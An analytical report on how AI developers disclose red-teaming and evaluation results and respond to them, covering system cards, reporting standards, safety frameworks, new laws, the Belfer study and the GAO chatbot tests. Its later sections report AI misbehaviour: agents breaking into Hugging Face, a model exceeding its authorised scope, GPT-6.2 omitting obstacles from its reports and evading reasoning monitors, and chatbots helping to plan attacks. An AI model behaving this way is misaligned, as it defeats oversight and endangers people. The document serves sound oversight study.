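Anthropic also reports no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for Opus 5. It grades jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker, how many tasks they unlock, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. A critical jailbreak would be serious on all four measures, so one that worked on only a single task would not qualify, however much damage that task could do.

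The same card quotes UK AISI's findings, but readers get only Anthropic's summary of the three firms' work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes this as the general pattern, because developers hold the information evaluators need and so largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what gets published and how people interpret it.

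Still, Anthropic named the firms, said how many hours they worked and reported the one success. Google DeepMind's May 2026 card for Gemini Omni Flash mentioned specialist red teams but gave no results.

### How much do developers disclose?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) is the most detailed study of what model reports contain. It compares three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. For example, a test graded by people needs different details from one graded by a model.

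A report could satisfy a criterion fully, partially or not at all. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently, and all three met to settle disagreements. They then sent the results to the companies' safety teams, who could object.

The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. Seven of the criteria were not met for any test in any of the reports. No report gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete result that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

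Small omissions can change what a score seems to mean. OpenAI reported no improvement from o1 to o3 on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer, with both scoring 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but a reader of the o3 report could not have known how much the choice mattered.

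STREAM came out after the three reports, so the companies could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that were already among the most open about these tests. Their study excludes red teaming, which this version of STREAM doesn't cover. Some of STREAM's criteria would be easy to apply to red teaming, though. The Opus 5 passage would lose marks for omitting the number of tasks and identifying the model only as "an earlier snapshot".

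In a broader but less detailed study, Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies against the 2023 White House commitments. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13%. Three of the 30 indicators deal directly with red teaming: whether the company does it internally, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the work covers the promised risks. Another covers whether the company reports the adversarial testing behind its decision to release a model.

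A score of zero means the researchers found too little public evidence from the company, which may have kept its promise without publishing anything. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), where 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues accept that security concerns may partly explain why companies publish so little about this. Security is a weaker reason for not disclosing whether outsiders red-team a model. The evidence stops at the end of 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current practice.

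Safety frameworks set out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it studied in 2024 all set capability thresholds, promised evaluations to detect when a model was approaching them, and listed protections to apply in response. Promises with this shared structure can still be imprecise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

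Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that aviation is a demanding comparison for such a young field. Their more useful figure is 51%, the score a hypothetical company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. Each of those practices has already been put in writing by at least one developer.

Most of the frameworks scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which the study associates with open-ended red teaming. This gap matters because OpenAI learned of several problems with DALL-E 3 through open-ended testing. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken a commitment. However, the study scores written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

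The three percentages measure different things, so they do not form a trend. A company could report its biological tests in detail while making only vague promises about the future.

The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a company survey with six questions on external testing before release. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mainly on public information. Five companies completed the survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Grades based on public information partly measure how much a company publishes, so a safe company that publishes little may be graded too low.

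### Do the results support the conclusions?

Critics of system cards argue that developers list test results and then state that the model is safe enough, without explaining how the results support that conclusion. A high score on a biology test could mean that the model is dangerous or that the test was easy. If the developer doesn't say in advance what score would worry it, it can present almost any result as consistent with the model being safe enough.

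The Gemini 2.5 Pro report partly supports this criticism. Google DeepMind compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. These results do not prove that the model could help someone make a weapon, because answering questions is only part of the work, but they are a reason to ask for an explanation of why it could not.

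The Opus 5 card explains more, but it relies on a comparison with Mythos 5. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated chemical and biological tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 was the less capable of the two in this field, citing additional evidence, and that it did not cross the threshold for helping to create novel weapons. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on Anthropic's earlier assessment of Mythos 5, so any error in that assessment would carry over to Opus 5.

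None of the three reports in the STREAM study described its elicitation fully enough for a reader to rule out a weak test as the cause of a low score.

Anthropic reasonably argues that when it has already applied the protections a threshold calls for, it may discuss in less detail whether the model has crossed that threshold, because the answer matters less. But the case for releasing the model then depends more on whether the protections work. The outside evidence on whether Opus 5's cyber safeguards work is the half-page about the three firms.

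### The case for withholding details

Developers and UK AISI have good reasons to keep test questions and working jailbreaks private. Wang and colleagues add that companies sometimes can't decide alone to publish information, for example when they have shared it with a government or another company.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress and has no product to sell, also withheld details of its tests in 2026. It tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan violent attacks. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the GAO withheld its prompts, its techniques and which chatbot had produced which results because it was worried that others might repeat the experiments.

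As a compromise, Reed and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish one example question with the dangerous parts removed and keep the rest secret. They also suggest asking a third party to confirm details the developer can't publish. The study gave credit for this when a developer cited security as its reason for leaving something out.

Security is a much better reason to withhold methods than to withhold basic facts. Anthropic could have given the number of tasks in the Opus 5 test without helping an attacker. Disclosing whether it had blocked the successful attack is slightly more sensitive, since admitting to an open weakness invites people to look for it, but a company that has fixed a problem can usually say so.

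A report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own trade body, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", as a way to confirm a company's results, add expertise and make the methods more independent. The company normally decides when an assessment is appropriate, which leaves developers considerable discretion over outside testing.

### What the law requires

Until California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, no law required developers to publish anything about outside testing. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risk, including the risk from models they use internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators.

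The law does not require developers to involve outside evaluators. A developer could comply by stating that it used none, and it can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why. The disclosure should still make it harder for companies to stay silent on whether outsiders took part, as several did in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of outside testing.

A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to make its framework less specific to reduce the risk of a fine.

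In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model, along with any available reports from independent evaluators. The public gets summaries where needed to deal with the risks. The office may therefore know much more about outside testing than readers of system cards do.

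New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 reports. Illinois has a separate measure, SB 315, so a report that satisfies California's rules may not be enough elsewhere. Anthropic already uses a single compliance framework for California and the EU, and developers will probably try to extend that approach as more states add rules.

### The Belfer Center study

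In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center tried to measure how often companies act on what testers find. They collected published evaluations and searched for a public response to each serious finding. They narrowed the material in steps.

| Step | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Evaluations published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
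| Findings | Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | Test results about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Significant findings | Those that met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Without an adequate public response | No "specific and proportionate" response on record | 154 |

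The figure of 154 out of 179 (86.0%) covers only adverse findings. It does not mean that developers ignored 86% of everything evaluators reported, because most of the 1,120 findings were not adverse. The researchers used developers' own frameworks to define a hazard, which makes it harder for companies to complain that they were held to an outside standard.

A response counted as specific and proportionate only if it was a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly "with explicit attribution", which presumably means linking it to the outside finding. OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent, for which it publicly credited CAISI, is the kind of response the definition describes. Neither a statement that a company is always improving its safeguards nor a new filter announced without mentioning the finding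 behind it would qualify.

A company can therefore fix a problem and still be among the 86%. It might retrain the model or fix the weakness in the next version without saying so. It might also stay silent to avoid drawing attention to older versions that still have the flaw, or because it examined the finding and concluded that the evaluator was wrong. Companies also had at most about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study came out.

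Because the study covers only published evaluations, it could underestimate or overestimate how responsive developers are. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen private reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and the study would miss any that stayed private. It would underestimate responsiveness if developers respond faster to private reports, and may overestimate it if evaluators have to leave their most embarrassing findings unpublished.

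The definition is also generous in that it does not require anyone outside the company to check that the mitigation worked. Some of the 25 findings with an adequate response may therefore still describe real weaknesses.

Deciding whether a response is proportionate takes judgement, and other researchers might have decided some cases differently. But they would have had to reverse 65 of the 154 negative judgements to bring the share below half, so the main result doesn't depend on a few borderline cases, unless the definition itself is too strict. Casper also co-wrote the argument by Charnock and colleagues for giving evaluators deeper access, so he has a known view on the subject, but the study's rules are clear enough for a sceptic to dispute.

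The researchers concluded that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that others can trace and verify. They found some take-up in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Casper and his co-authors compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix. Brundage and colleagues write that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. Requiring developers to answer each serious finding publicly within a fixed time, even if only to reject it, would remove much of the uncertainty in the 86% figure.

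### How four companies answered the GAO

The GAO's report, released the same day as the Belfer study, shows how hard it can be to classify a company's response. Investigators posed as ordinary users in spring 2026. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electricity grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). All four refused some requests, but each supplied usable information within 12 hours of testing.

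The GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable", though the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. Some of the chatbots' information was wrong, including a suggested attack date that did not match any scheduled event and some of the maps.

According to IBTimes UK, Google said the tests involved earlier models and pointed to continuing improvements. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said it had strengthened its safety measures since the tests, and Anthropic described additional protections. Anthropic also asked whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit. Without that comparison, the report provides stronger evidence that the safeguards failed than that the failures made an attack easier.

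OpenAI gave the most concrete reply. It took the requests behind 325 of the responses it had reviewed and replayed them on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company verified this. Like any fixed set of attacks, a replay also cannot adapt when the model refuses, as the investigators presumably would have by rewording their requests.

Under the Belfer Center's definition, a general claim of improvement would probably not count as a response. OpenAI's replay might not count either, because it was a test rather than a mitigation. All four companies may still have made real improvements between the spring and November, but an outsider can't tell how much safer their products became. The GAO didn't identify the chatbots in its detailed results, which makes it harder to check any one company's progress.

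The companies' behaviour during the tests is also hard to interpret. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

### Fixes on the record

Testing has led to changes in some well-documented cases. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the ideal to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a developer decides on a release. The ChatGPT Agent repair came close to this, and OpenAI changed its final experiments on gpt-oss after outside reviews. The cycle was incomplete for GPT-5.5 because UK AISI could not check the final version. OpenAI said that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the repair, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*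 (2026) argues that the public was left relying on OpenAI's word.

Companies also fix problems that their own staff find. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 showed that, in conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model sometimes wrote overlong answers and suggested substitute methods of self-harm that clinicians dispute. Before release, Anthropic changed the standing instructions the model receives on its consumer site, Claude.ai. In long test conversations, the model responded appropriately 90% of the time with a near-final version of those instructions, compared with 69% without any.

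Each figure has a margin of error of nine points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The fix also protects only people who use Claude.ai. Businesses that build their own products on Opus 5 have to write their own instructions, which Anthropic encourages them to do.

OpenAI made a different kind of change to GPT-6 Astra, training it so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This means OpenAI doesn't have to apply the strictest rules to everyone, but it depends on flagging the right people. An attacker who opened a new account might avoid the stricter rules for a while.

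After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August 2026, once new safety requirements were in place. Delaying training was a significant step for a company racing competitors, but OpenAI took it only after its agents had attacked another company.

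### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer's strongest response to a bad test result is to withhold the model from the public. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

OpenAI's decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a commercial release, even at a company that had announced a successor to its flagship only weeks after the original. It is weaker evidence about how companies respond to outside evaluators, since OpenAI was acting on its own results. OpenAI also made the decision after a summer of incidents and under public pressure, so the same results a year earlier might have led to a different decision.

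The case also shows a bias in the published record. Developers write system cards for the models they release, and OpenAI is not known to have published one for GPT-6.1 Astra. System cards therefore cover models that passed testing, or that the developer considered safe enough with added protections, and omit those withheld because of test results. If other companies have quietly abandoned models for similar reasons, published reports make testing look less influential than it is.

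OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2, in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the usual sections on capabilities, threats and safeguards. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the Substack writer thezvi quotes the card's main safety results, several of which are unfavourable.

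OpenAI found that the two GPT-6.2 models were easier to jailbreak than before, and changed the conditions under which they refuse high-risk requests. thezvi credits the company with reporting this plainly but says the problem is only partly mitigated. On most alignment tests the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

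OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra with some of the problems unsolved, relying partly on stronger safeguards and monitoring. It may have had good reason to release this model after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Without published results for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell how much the decision reflected better behaviour and how much it reflected better controls.
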